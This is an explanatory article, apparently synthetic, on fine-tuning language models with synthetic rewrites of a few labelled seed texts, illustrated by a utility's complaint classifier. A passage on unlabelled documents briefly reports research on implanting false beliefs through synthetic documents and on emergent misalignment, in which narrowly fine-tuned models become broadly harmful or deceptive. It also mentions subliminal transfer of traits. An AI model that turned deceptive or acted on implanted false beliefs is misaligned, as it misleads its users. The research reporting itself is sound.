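# Training a language model on synthetic rewrites of a few seed texts: how little data changes its classifications, and what else it changes

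## Seed texts, rewrites and how fine-tuning changes a classification

Text classification means giving each text one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam". A large language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It can classify texts without special preparation, but its labels often differ from the ones a particular user wants. Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a comparatively small dataset, can change those labels. A user who has only a few dozen examples, called seed texts, can have a language model, called the generator, write the rest of the dataset. Any text the generator produces from a seed text is a rewrite, from a close paraphrase to a new example of the same kind.

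Suppose a utility wants to sort incoming complaints into "urgent" and "routine", and its staff have labelled 44 old ones. They use 24 as training seeds, 12 per class, and a generator writes 10 rewrites of each, which gives 240 new training texts. The other 20 are held-back seeds, used only for testing. One urgent training seed reads "Water is coming through the kitchen ceiling right next to the fuse box." A close rewrite might be "There's a leak above my fuse box and it's getting worse", and a looser one "The meter cupboard is wet and I can hear buzzing". If the generator adds that a plumber fixed the leak last week, the rewrite probably no longer fits its "urgent" label, an error called label drift.

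In a set-up like this one, "self-supervised" means that people write and label only the seeds. Each rewrite inherits its seed's label, so all 240 labels come from 24 human judgements. But the term usually means learning from unlabelled text, where the text itself supplies the right answers, such as the next word of a web page. Calling a classifier "self-supervised" therefore doesn't make clear whether anyone labelled any data.

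Anaby-Tavor, Carmeli and colleagues (2019), in *Do Not Have Enough Data?*, introduced LAMBADA, which fine-tunes the early language model GPT-2 on as few as five labelled sentences per class and has it write new sentences for a given label. GPT-2 writes ten times as many sentences as the user needs, and a classifier trained only on the original sentences selects those it most confidently assigns to the intended label. With five examples per class, the accuracy of BERT, then a standard model for classification, rose from 53.3% to 75.7% on airline queries but only from 67.2% to 68.6% on telecom support questions. Anaby-Tavor and colleagues attributed the large gain to the airline data's uneven classes, since the generator could add examples to the small ones. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, generated instructions of every kind rather than data for a single classifier.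 They wrote 175 seed tasks by hand, prompted GPT-3 with them repeatedly until they had about 52,000 instructions, and trained GPT-3 on the result. For classification tasks they had GPT-3 produce the label first and then a text to fit it, because in the other order the texts leaned towards one label (in a task about spotting grammar errors, most sentences came out grammatical). A co-author checked 200 items and found only 54% valid in every part, yet GPT-3's score on unfamiliar tasks, a measure of word overlap with reference answers, rose from 6.8 to 39.9. *REFINE-AF* (2025) started from the same 175 seeds.

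In Self-Instruct, GPT-3 generated the data it was then fine-tuned on, while in LAMBADA, GPT-2 generated training data for a separate classifier. When a model trains on its own rewrites, the seeds are the only outside information, so the data can make the model more consistent about what it could already produce, including its mistakes. A different generator, often a larger one, can add knowledge that the trained model lacks, but it can also pass on the generator's habits.

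### How a language model assigns a label

The simplest way to get a label is to ask for it. A prompt gives the complaint, asks whether it is urgent or routine, and ends with "Answer:". The model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the label is whichever of "urgent" and "routine" has the higher probability. The rule that matches each class to a string of text is called a verbalizer. Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*, used a capital letter followed by the class name, and allowed the model to output only those strings.

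One can also bypass the vocabulary and train a new output layer. At every token the model computes a long list of numbers, the hidden state, and the hidden state at the last token depends on the whole text. The output layer multiplies that last state *s* by a small matrix *W* and adds constants *b*, which gives one score per class: *z* = *Ws* + *b*. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. For two classes with scores *u* (urgent) and *r* (routine),

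p(urgent) = exp(*u*) / (exp(*u*) + exp(*r*)).

A new output layer normally starts from random weights, so its labels are meaningless until training has begun. A model that answers with a label word can give usable answers before fine-tuning, so one can compare its labels before and after. An output layer also needs access to the model's hidden states, so *Speech-Based Cognitive Screening* (2025), which compares ways to adapt language models to a medical screening task, used one only on open-weight models (those whose weights are public).

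The two methods seem about equally accurate. Yousefiramandi and Cooney compared them on two sets of patents, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for the output layer and 7-billion-parameter Mistral models for the label words, and neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.24 and p = 0.51). The output layer was less reliable, though. With one small instruction-tuned Llama model, it failed to converge and scored 0.60 on the first patent set, while the same model trained on label words scored 0.80. Sood and Savelka (2026), in *Punching Above Their Weight*, tested Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions, with an output layer that scores each candidate answer. The output layer was two to three percentage points more accurate in models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, but the gap closed above about 3 billion. Their training sets ranged from about 1,100 to 40,000 examples, so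 it is hard to say what would happen with the utility's 240.

How the answer is read from the model can matter far more than that. On HellaSwag, a test where the model picks the most plausible of four endings, Sood and Savelka scored models that had not been fine-tuned in two ways: by the most probable answer letter, and by the probability of each ending written out in full. The 0.6-billion-parameter model got 25.6% by letter, which is about chance, and 36.3% by full ending. The 8-billion-parameter model instead scored higher by letter, with 80.1% compared with 55.2% by full ending. Anyone who reads labels one way before fine-tuning and the other way afterwards could therefore report a large change that the training did not cause.

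### Log-odds, loss and a single training step

A bare label hides a good deal. If the probability of "urgent" for some complaint goes from 0.02 to 0.10, the label stays "routine" although the model has moved a long way. The label log-odds make such a move visible:

label log-odds = ln( p(urgent) / p(routine) ).

Log-odds of zero mean that the model is evenly split, positive values favour "urgent", and negative values favour "routine". In the case just given, if "routine" takes the rest of the probability, the log-odds go from −3.9 to −2.2. With an output layer, the log-odds equal the difference between the two scores, *u* − *r*. With label words, some probability goes to other words, but the ratio of the two labels' probabilities is still well defined. If a label has several tokens, its probability is the product of the tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it.

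Classifiers are nearly always trained to minimize the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Suppose the model gives the leak by the fuse box a probability of 0.4 for "urgent" and 0.6 for "routine". The log-odds are ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41, so the model classifies the complaint as routine. The correct label is "urgent", so the loss is −ln 0.4 = 0.92. The slope of the loss is p(urgent) − 1 = −0.6 with respect to the urgent score *u* and +0.6 with respect to the routine score *r*. A step of size 0.5 against the slope therefore raises *u* by 0.3 and lowers *r* by 0.3. The log-odds rise by 0.6 to +0.19, the probability of "urgent" rises to 0.55, and the loss falls to 0.60, so the model now classifies the complaint as urgent. The slope has shrunk to 0.45 in magnitude, so another step of the same size would change the scores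 less. The slope keeps shrinking as the probability approaches one but never quite reaches zero, so a model that keeps training on the same few texts keeps raising the probability it gives to their correct labels.

This arithmetic changes the scores directly, whereas real training changes the model's weights, which are used for every text. A training step on the leak text therefore also shifts the log-odds for a gas smell, a billing query and any other complaint the model may later classify. Fine-tuning on 240 texts is useful only because it affects other texts in this way, but nothing in the loss limits the effect to complaints.

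For label words, the loss is the sum of the same negative logarithms over the tokens of the correct label. Yousefiramandi and Cooney followed common practice and left the prompt out of the loss, so the model conditions on the complaint but isn't trained to write one.

### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning lets such steps change every weight in the model. For a model with billions of weights this takes a great deal of memory, and each new task produces another complete copy. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, avoids both. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each original weight matrix *W*₀ and add to it the product of two thin matrices:

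*W* = *W*₀ + (α/*r*) *BA*.

If *W*₀ has *d* rows and *k* columns, then *B* is *d* by *r* and *A* is *r* by *k*. The rank *r* (unrelated to the routine score above) is a small number that the user picks, and α is a constant that sets the scale. Training changes only *A* and *B*. *A* starts with random values and *B* with zeros, so their product is zero and training starts from exactly the original model. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, which has about 16.8 million weights, LoRA at rank 8 trains 65,536 numbers, or 1 in 256. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the file that each task needs from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Subtracting the product restores the original weights, which makes it easy to run the same test on the model with and without its fine-tuning.

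Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, the part of the network that lets tokens use information from one another. *LoRA Without Regret*, a later report of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, found that LoRA works better when applied to all the layers, and then matches full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets. Using LoRA therefore has no obvious disadvantage for the utility.

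Even the smallest adapter has more than enough trainable weights to memorise the label of every training text. Thinking Machines counted about 3 million trainable weights for an 8-billion-parameter model at rank 1, the lowest possible rank, while the utility's 240 two-way labels contain at most 240 bits of information.

### Labelled rewrites and unlabelled documents

So far the model has learned from complaints paired with labels. These labelled rewrites teach it directly which label goes with which text, and it has to infer any general rule from the examples.

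Synthetic document fine-tuning can change a classification without any labelled examples. Suppose the generator writes a safety bulletin, a page from a staff handbook and a local news story, all on the assumption that water near electrical equipment is an emergency. The model trains on them as if they were ordinary pretraining text, with a loss on every token. When someone later asks it about the leak by the fuse box, its log-odds may have moved towards "urgent" because of what it now believes. Here "believes" describes behaviour, following Sutradhar and Roger (2026), who say in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* that a model believes a fact when it behaves as if it does.

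Sutradhar and Roger also found that training on such documents had changed a classification unintentionally. They fine-tuned separate copies of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, each on 10,000 documents about a single false fact. To test whether this had damaged the model's general ability to tell real things from fictional ones, they had it complete the sentence "Is *e* real or fictional? It is", with 24 real and 24 fictional names in place of *e*, and compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional", the two quantities used to compute a label log-odds. The original model separated the two groups well, but the fine-tuned copies lost much of that ability. Narrow training can have much worse effects outside its subject. In emergent misalignment, for example, a model becomes broadly harmful or deceptive after fine-tuning on a narrow, flawed dataset.

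Training on synthetic documents is less certain to produce the intended change than training on labelled pairs. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) found that synthetic documents often, but not always, implant a belief that the model acts on. The wording also has to vary, because extra copies of the same text don't have the same effect as rewrites. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of invented chatbots, such as one that answers every question in German, without examples of the behaviour being tested. When the training set repeated each description word for word, the model performed the described task about 0% of the time, no better than the 2% for GPT-3 without this fine-tuning. When paraphrases made up a tenth of the set, with the total size unchanged, the model did significantly better than that baseline.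 The main experiments used 300 paraphrases of each description.

The two methods can be combined. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on synthetic documents about a Model Spec, a statement of how a developer wants its model to behave, and then fine-tuned them on examples of good conduct. Two models fine-tuned on identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which Spec the earlier documents had discussed. The experiment concerned values, and a two-way sorting task may behave differently. Still, it suggests that fine-tuning on the utility's 240 labelled complaints might produce one rule in a model already trained on the safety bulletin and another in a model that was not.

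## Choosing the seed texts and deciding whether to train at all

Before generating any rewrites, the utility can put its 24 labelled complaints into a prompt, add a sentence on what counts as urgent, and ask a model to classify the 20 held-back ones. This prompt baseline uses the same human judgements as fine-tuning would and takes minutes to set up. If it sorts the complaints well enough, there is little reason to train anything. Showing that a fine-tuned model beats a prompt without examples is much weaker evidence for training, because the seeds might have helped just as much inside the prompt.

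### When fine-tuning overtakes a prompt

In *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024) measured how many labelled texts a small fine-tuned model needs to beat a larger prompted one. They fine-tuned the small models BERT and RoBERTa on growing portions of eight datasets and compared them with prompted models such as GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B, which received instructions either alone or with labelled examples. The small models needed about 100 labels on average, but the number varied greatly between tasks.

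The table compares the best fine-tuned model with the best prompted model. The first number in each cell is how many labels fine-tuning needs to beat prompting on average. The second is how many it needs to win even after subtracting a standard deviation from the fine-tuned model's score and adding a standard deviation to the prompted model's, to allow for unlucky runs.

| Dataset and task | Classes | Labels needed to beat instructions alone | Labels needed to beat instructions with examples |
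|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, sentiment | 2 | 350; 900 | 9,000; 20,000 |
| MRPC, whether two sentences mean the same | 2 | 350; 500 | 375; 700 |
| CoLA, whether a sentence is grammatical | 2 | 350; 700 | 500; never |
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions | 2 | 4,250; 6,000 | 5,000; never |
| AG News, news topic | 4 | 40; 60 | 300; 800 |
| TREC, type of question | 6 | 30; 50 | 250; 600 |
| SNIPS, what a user wants | 7 | 30; 40 | 50; never |
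| DBPedia, topic | 14 | 40; 40 | 50; 100 |

The median of the average-case figures in the last column is about 340, so "100 labels" is optimistic for anyone who would put the seeds in the prompt. Every two-class task needed at least 350 labels, and the utility has 24 seeds for its two-class task.

These figures apply to BERT and RoBERTa, but larger models need far fewer labels. Pecher and colleagues also fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models with LoRA. With only 10 labelled texts, these models scored close to their results on the full datasets, and they needed only a small number of texts to beat the prompted models. Ten texts can hardly teach a complicated rule, so the models probably learned mostly what kind of answer the task required.

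The prompted models in that comparison date from 2024 or earlier, and newer tests give mixed results. Yousefiramandi and Cooney gave Claude Opus 4.6 five labelled patents in its prompt, and it trailed a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with LoRA by 3.7 points on one patent set and 3.3 on the other. But the Llama model had learned from a whole training set, so the two models did not have the same labels to work with. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (Proboszcz and Cichosz, 2026) found almost no gap on 15 sets of biomedical articles. Prompts with examples reached nearly 0.5 and fine-tuned transformer models reached 0.5 on the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a model ranks relevant articles above irrelevant ones.

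*Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026), the broadest of the newer tests, replaced the trained models from 24 published papers with prompted ones. A prompt alone was good enough on about a quarter of the test sets, mostly those that required a single judgement with a plain label. When it fell short, this was usually because the label's name left out a convention the annotators had followed. For example, the label "urgent" doesn't specify whether a broken heater counts in July. With 500 labels, adjusting the questions and calibrating the answers closed most of the gap without training, and LoRA closed almost all of it.

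Training on a few dozen labelled texts can also go wrong by chance. *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* (2026) used 16 labelled texts per class, close to the utility's 12. On 11 datasets, full fine-tuning averaged 84.7% and LoRA 86.2%, and both varied a lot between runs. Prompt-based fine-tuning, which trains the model to fill in a label word, averaged 90.5%. This is a reason for the utility to train the model to produce label words rather than add a new output layer.

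More examples in the prompt don't always help either. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) tested five models on 200 news articles and found no number of examples that suited all of them. Some large models may do worse with examples on a task they already handle well. In *The Few-shot Dilemma* (2025), which had models classify software requirements, Llama 3.1 8B beat a fine-tuned BERT-type model by 1% with 10 to 20 selected examples, while the smaller Gemma 3 4B got worse with more examples. The utility should therefore try its prompt with no seeds, with a few and with all 24.

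### Which texts to label

Suppose the utility has thousands of unlabelled complaints and time to label 44. A random draw gives it seeds that resemble the complaints the model will later classify, but few from any rare class. If one complaint in 50 is urgent, a random 44 will include about one urgent complaint. To get more, the utility can have a prompted model roughly sort the complaints into urgent and non-urgent, then draw at random from both piles.

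People who pick seeds by hand tend to pick typical ones, which are easy to label but add little. If the model gives "urgent" a probability *p*, and its probabilities are about right, the expected information in a human label is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits.

The entropy of the model's prediction is 0.14 bits for water pouring onto a fuse box (*p* = 0.98) and 1 bit, about seven times as much, for a slow drip a metre from a socket (*p* = 0.5). Training also moves the model further on the drip, because the size of the loss's slope is 0.5 there but only 0.02 for the fuse box if the label is "urgent". Ten rewrites of the drip complaint could move the boundary between the classes, while ten rewrites of the fuse box complaint would mostly train the model to do what it already does.

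In active learning, a person labels the texts the model is least sure about, the model trains on them, and the cycle repeats. *Data Collection and Quality Challenges in Deep Learning* (2021) describes these texts as the examples likely to improve accuracy the most.

However, the evidence for it at this scale is weak. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to spot hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. They started with 30 labelled comments and added 50 per round until they had 530. Two of their four selection methods favoured comments the classifier was unsure about, and two favoured variety. None reliably beat a random draw. Selecting by entropy, the quantity *H* above, came closest, averaging 0.658 over the rounds with human labels, compared with 0.647 for random choice. A language model had already narrowed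 the pool to comments about immigration, so selection might help more in an unfiltered pool.

Selecting texts by the model's uncertainty also misses those it gets confidently wrong. If the model gives a complaint about a faint smell of gas a 0.02 probability of being "urgent", a search for uncertain texts will skip that complaint, while a random draw might include it.

Coverage matters more for rewriting than for ordinary labelling, because rewrites stay close to their seeds. If no seed mentions gas, the 240 training texts probably won't either. The utility can list the kinds of complaint it receives and check that each has at least one seed, preferably two. A list on paper is enough for 44 complaints, but a program can do this for a larger pool. *Introducing GIST* (Zadimoghaddam and Fahrbach, 2026) describes an algorithm that selects a subset for both diversity and usefulness.

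### Choosing seeds by the rewrites they produce

Once the texts are labelled, the user still has to decide which ones to show the generator. In *Use Random Selection for Now*, Cegin, Pecher and colleagues (2024) drew 20 random seeds per class from seven datasets and had three generators write five new texts for each seed. They varied only the examples in the request, comparing eight selection methods with random selection and with no examples. They then trained a separate classifier on the seeds and the new texts.

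Random examples gave the best classifier most often, in 20 of 63 cases, followed by examples similar to the seed, in 16. When the test texts came from a different source, such as tweets for a classifier trained on Yelp reviews, showing the generator dissimilar texts from its own earlier output worked best most often, but in only 14 of 63 cases. Because the gains were small and inconsistent, Cegin and colleagues recommend random examples as the default.

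A more direct method is to try many sets of seeds and keep whichever helps most. Xue, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AUTOGETS*, did this with 39,100 messages from a company's ticketing system, which fall into 15 classes. Their program picks some training messages from one class, has GPT-3.5 write new messages from them, retrains the classifier, tests it, and starts again with another set. They compared three ways to search:

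- a window that slides across a two-dimensional map of the messages and draws seeds from each square
- a larger window that shrinks wherever the results look promising
- a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates sets of seeds from anywhere in the class

No search method was best overall, and the choice of method affected the results far less than the class did. For the smallest class, with 180 messages, recall (the share of its messages that the classifier finds) rose by up to a third, from 0.33 to about 0.44. For a class of 8,529 messages, recall rose by at most 0.35%.

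Improving results for one class often made them worse for another. In the sliding-window runs targeting recall, one of the 15 classes lost between 2% and 9% of its recall in each of the 14 searches that targeted a different class. It is therefore worth checking "routine" even when generating rewrites only for "urgent".

A search like this also needs thousands of labelled test messages. Xue and colleagues used a fifth of their data to guide the search and kept another fifth out of it, because the best of many attempts scores higher on the messages used to choose it than it would on new ones. The utility has only 20 held-back complaints, so if it tried 50 sets of seeds on them, much of the best set's score would be due to luck.

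### Google's selection of a few hundred expert labels

The most striking claim for careful selection comes from Google's advertising business. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, replaced about 100,000 crowdsourced labels with fewer than 500 expert ones when training models to detect unsafe ads. Their selection works as a loop:

1. A prompted model labels a very large set of ads, for example as clickbait or benign.
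2. A program clusters the two groups separately and looks for clusters that overlap.
3. Within each overlap it finds pairs of ads that lie close together but have different labels. If there are too many, it favours pairs that cover more of the space.
4. Experts label these pairs. A random part of their labels goes to testing and the rest to fine-tuning.
5. The fine-tuned model starts the next round. The loop stops when the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with one another, or when it stops improving.

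The pairs are borderline, and they come from different stretches of the border, so the method combines uncertainty with coverage.

Krause and Chang measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of texts on which two labellers agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two employees label the utility's 44 complaints, each calls half of them urgent, and they agree on 40. Then *p*ₒ is 0.91, *p*ₑ is 0.5 and κ is 0.82. Raw agreement can mislead when one class is rare. If two people each mark 5% of ads as unsafe, they agree on 90.5% by chance, so even 95% agreement gives a κ of only 0.47.

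The results depended heavily on the size of the model:

| Model and task | κ with experts after about 100,000 crowd labels | κ with experts after selected expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters, simpler task | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 1.8 billion parameters, harder task | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, simpler task | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, harder task | 0.23 | 0.38 |

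The smaller model performed no better, but it needed far fewer labels. The larger one improved by 56% and 65% but remained well below the experts' agreement with one another, which was 0.81 on the simpler task and 0.78 on the harder one. Krause and Chang give the number of training texts for the simpler task as about 400 in one place and 450 in another, and 250 for the harder task. These training sets are 220 to 400 times smaller. The 10,000 in the title refers to larger production models, for which they publish no scores.

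The gain is hard to attribute to the selection alone, because the labels also changed from crowdsourced to expert and the share of unsafe ads rose from about 5% to about 40%. The crowd's labels agreed with the experts' at only 0.59 and 0.41, so better labels may explain much of the gain. The test ads also came from the same selection, which probably favoured the model trained on ads of that kind. Training a model on a few hundred random ads with expert labels would have helped to separate these causes. Since all the ads were real, the study supports labelling a few hundred more texts at least as much as it supports generating synthetic rewrites of a few dozen.

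### What one wrong seed does

Krause and Chang say that expert labels reliably beat crowdsourced ones only when κ is above 0.8, although in their harder task expert labels did better at 0.78. Label quality matters even more when a generator writes many versions of each seed.

Suppose one of the utility's 24 seeds has the wrong label. With ten rewrites per seed, 10 of the 240 examples are wrong. This can do harm even though the error rate stays at 4.2%, because the 10 wrong examples are all about the same thing.

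Suppose one complaint in 12 mentions a smell of gas, and all of these are urgent. If staff had labelled 240 real complaints with the same error rate, about 20 would mention gas, and on average roughly one of those would have the wrong label. A model that matches these proportions gives a gas complaint a 0.95 probability of being urgent, or log-odds of ln(19/1) = 2.9. With 24 seeds, only two mention gas. If one of them has the wrong label, the training set contains 10 gas complaints marked "urgent" and 10 marked "routine", so the log-odds are zero. If the mislabelled seed is the only one about gas, all 10 examples train the model to treat a smell of gas as routine. Automatic filtering may not catch this, because if it compares each rewrite with its seed's label, all 10 will pass.

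If each label has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong label among 24 is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%. If a second person labels the same texts and makes independent errors at the same rate, the chance that both mislabel at least one of the same texts is about 6%. In practice people tend to mislabel the same difficult texts, so the real figure will be higher, but the second check is still well worth making because it takes only 24 extra judgements.

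Borderline seeds are therefore risky as well as useful, since people are most likely to mislabel them and a rewrite is most likely to drift across the line. One remedy is to drop the texts people disagree about. *Calpric* (2020), a system for labelling privacy policies, discards any label on which fewer than 80% of crowdworkers agree. With only a few dozen seeds, this would throw away many of the most informative ones. The utility would do better to find out why its staff disagree and write down a rule. The ideal seeds are texts that the model is unsure about but that staff can label confidently once they have the rule. In a pilot by Hakimi and colleagues, a single question about hostility produced very low agreement (κ = 0.175). They split it into two, whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrays the group negatively, and agreement rose to 0.49 on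 a similar scale. The split also improved GPT-5.2's labels, so a clearer rule can help the prompt baseline too.

### Prompt, label or generate

For the utility, the decision could go as follows.

1. Draw the held-back complaints at random before choosing any seeds. If they were all borderline, they would make every model look worse than it is. Have two people label everything, and settle the disagreements with a written rule.
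2. Put the rule in a prompt and test it with no seeds, a few seeds and all of them. Compare these versions on the training seeds, leaving each seed out of the prompt while the model classifies it, and use the held-back complaints only for the winner. If it is accurate enough and the longer prompt is affordable, stop here. Twenty texts can't separate a prompt that gets 16 right from one that gets 18, so a narrow win for training later on would mean little.
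3. If the prompt falls short, read its mistakes. Many will probably come from a convention that nobody wrote down, and a sentence in the prompt may fix them. Where the staff still disagree with one another, fine-tuning has no consistent answer to learn.
4. If mistakes remain and there are unlabelled complaints, label more of them. Going from 24 to 240 real examples takes 216 labels, which is under four hours' work at a minute each. At the 8 cents per label that Hakimi and colleagues paid crowdworkers, it would cost about $18. Mix random complaints with borderline ones, and cover every kind on the list.
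5. Generate rewrites when real texts are the bottleneck, for instance because urgent complaints are rare, privacy rules keep them out of reach, or only an expensive specialist can label them. Use seeds whose labels both people accept, and also train a copy of the model on the 24 seeds alone, since otherwise nobody will know whether the rewrites added anything.

If there are plenty of unlabelled texts but little human time to label them, a large model can label real complaints instead of inventing new ones. Hakimi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label about 26,000 comments for $28. For three of the four base models they tried, classifiers trained on nearly all of these comments beat classifiers trained on 3,800 human labels, which cost $316. The classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels were also more confident when they were wrong, which makes their mistakes harder to find. This mainly suits a utility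 that wants a small, cheap classifier, because a model that labels complaints well enough to train another one has already passed the prompt baseline.

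## Generating labelled rewrites and filtering them

The utility has 24 labelled seeds and must decide how far a rewrite may depart from its seed. A rewrite that keeps every fact almost certainly keeps the label, but it teaches the model little beyond ignoring the wording. Changing the problem described in the complaint can teach the model more, but it also makes the seed's label more likely to be wrong for the rewrite.

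### Six ways to generate a rewrite

The table shows a short prompt for each method and a text that a generator might return. The seed is the urgent complaint "Water is coming through the kitchen ceiling right next to the fuse box."

| Method | Prompt | Possible rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Close paraphrase | Reword this complaint and keep every fact. | There's water dripping through my kitchen ceiling, just beside the fuse box. |
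| New example | Here are five urgent complaints. Write another one about a different problem. | The socket behind the washing machine sparks when I switch it on. |
| Assigned attributes | Write an urgent complaint like this one, as a text message of under 15 words from a tenant, about a shared stairwell. | water running down stairwell wall onto the meters, lights keep flickering, pls send someone |
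| Retrieved text | Turn this forum post about a flooded cellar into an urgent complaint like the examples. | Our cellar flooded overnight and the freezer down there is still plugged in. |
| Aimed at an error | A classifier labelled this complaint "routine", but it is urgent. Write another that tests the same point. | There's only a small damp patch, but the light switch in the middle of it tingles. |
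| Model to be trained | The new-example prompt, sent to the model that the utility will later train. | Water is leaking onto the electrical panel in my kitchen. Please help. |

Showing the generator several real texts helps it write new examples. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026), which tests synthetic data for languages with little training material, puts ten randomly drawn real examples in the prompt.

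A generator tends to write complaints of similar length from similar people, and assigning attributes to each rewrite prevents this. Four lengths, five kinds of writer and six settings make 120 combinations, enough to give every rewrite in a class its own. Using the same 120 for both classes keeps the attributes from predicting the label, although features that the seeds share still need contrast examples. The reason for the label can also be an attribute. In *LLM-Guided Semantic Bootstrapping for Interpretable Text Classification with Tsetlin Machines*, Gao, Yadav and colleagues (2026) first have GPT-4o list reasons why a text might belong to a class, such as "positive due to plot" for a film review. For each reason, GPT-4o then writes short, typical examples of 15 to 20 words, followed by examples with other sentence structures and then examples with new vocabulary. The researchers designed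 these stages for a classifier that learns readable rules about which words occur together, and a language model probably needs them less. But the list of reasons would suit the utility, where "urgent" covers electrical danger, gas and a house without heating.

A generator that answers the same prompt thousands of times starts to repeat itself. *SYNTHESIZRR* (Divekar and Durrett, 2024) gives the generator a different real document each time. A search program uses each seed as a query to fetch related news articles or product descriptions, and the generator turns each one into a text with the seed's label. The search compares embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. Their cosine similarity is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts have little in common. Divekar and Durrett kept documents with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.9 to exclude unrelated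 texts and near-copies. In 8,000 generated product reviews, the generator named 2,718 different organisations when it worked from documents and 480 when it worked from 32 example reviews alone, compared with 3,943 in real reviews.

Ziegler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *CRAFT Your Dataset*, searched 383 million web documents to turn 8 or 32 seeds into as many as 25,000 examples. They tested question answering, summarization and recipes, so the results may not carry over to classification. With 32 seeds, accuracy on biology questions rose from 65.7% after training on the seeds alone to 80.4% after training on 25,000 examples. Recipes got worse as the dataset grew, apparently because the search ran out of relevant documents. A utility that, for privacy reasons, can't use its customers' complaints could search public forum posts in the same way.

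The remaining two methods use the trained model to decide what kind of texts to generate. In *LLM2LLM*, Lee, Wattanawong and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the seeds, tested it on the same seeds, and had GPT-3.5 write new examples only for the ones it still got wrong. They added these to the training set and repeated the cycle up to ten times. In *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026) look for texts that are hard for the model rather than texts it gets wrong. They record the probability that a classifier gives to the correct label throughout training, and count a text as ambiguous if that probability fluctuates a lot. One of their four prompts asks the generator for more ambiguous texts. For the utility, these would be complaints like the slow drip a metre from a socket.

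In *SELF-GUIDE*, Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Vicuna 7B, an early chat model, on data it had generated itself. Given an instruction and three examples, the model wrote an input for a randomly chosen label, then labelled that input again from scratch. They kept the pairs that passed some simple filters. Average accuracy on seven classification tasks was 33.2% with prompting, 45.0% after fine-tuning on the three examples alone, and 47.7% after fine-tuning on the generated pairs.

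### What rewrites can add

The generator knows about the utility's rule only what the seeds and the prompt tell it, plus whatever it can guess from its own training. Let *f* be the rule by which the staff decide what is urgent, *S* the labelled seeds, *G* everything the generator brings, including the prompt, and *R* the rewrites. Once *S* and *G* are fixed, only random sampling determines *R*. Therefore

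I(*f*; *R* | *S*, *G*) = 0,

where I stands for mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. The utility can generate 240 rewrites or 240,000, and they will still reveal nothing about its rule beyond what the seeds and the generator already contained. The labels of 24 seeds contain at most 24 bits.

Suppose the staff treat a broken heater as urgent in winter and routine in July. If neither the seeds nor the prompt mentions this, the generator's label is a guess, and ten rewrites about heaters only repeat it. One sentence stating the rule in the prompt would fix all ten labels. A retrieved document doesn't help here, because it shows how people describe a broken heater but not how the staff would label it.

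Rewrites from a separate generator can pass its knowledge to the trained model, for instance that buzzing from a damp meter cupboard is dangerous. Even rewrites the model generates itself vary the wording, which makes it less likely to associate "urgent" with the phrase "kitchen ceiling", and they train it to answer with a label. A generator can also pass on traits unrelated to the task, which is called subliminal learning.

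This explains why rewrites should help a great deal when there are few seeds and very little when there are many. Suppose a classifier's error falls in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of real texts per class, and the generator's knowledge is worth another 20 real texts per class. If the error is 30% at *n* = 10, the rest follows:

| Real texts per class | Error without rewrites | Error with rewrites | Reduction, in points |
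|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30.0% | 17.3% | 12.7 |
| 25 | 19.0% | 14.1% | 4.8 |
| 50 | 13.4% | 11.3% | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.0% | 2.97% | 0.03 |

The numbers are invented, but results from real tasks show the same pattern. On CaseHOLD, a multiple-choice test about court rulings, Lee and colleagues raised accuracy from 33.9% to 66.5% by adding 490 generated examples to 225 real ones. This was better than using 450 real examples (46.3%) and slightly worse than using 900 (69.4%). When they started with 45,000 real examples, adding generated ones raised accuracy only from 87.9% to 88.1%.

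A classifier trained on real data can still do much better than one trained on rewrites. Divekar and Durrett used 50 seeds per class, or 100 for two-class tasks. Averaged over six tasks, a classifier trained on the seeds reached 80.3%, one trained on thousands of retrieval-based rewrites reached 81.4%, and one trained on real data reached 89.4%. The rewrites closed about an eighth of the gap between the seeds and the real data.

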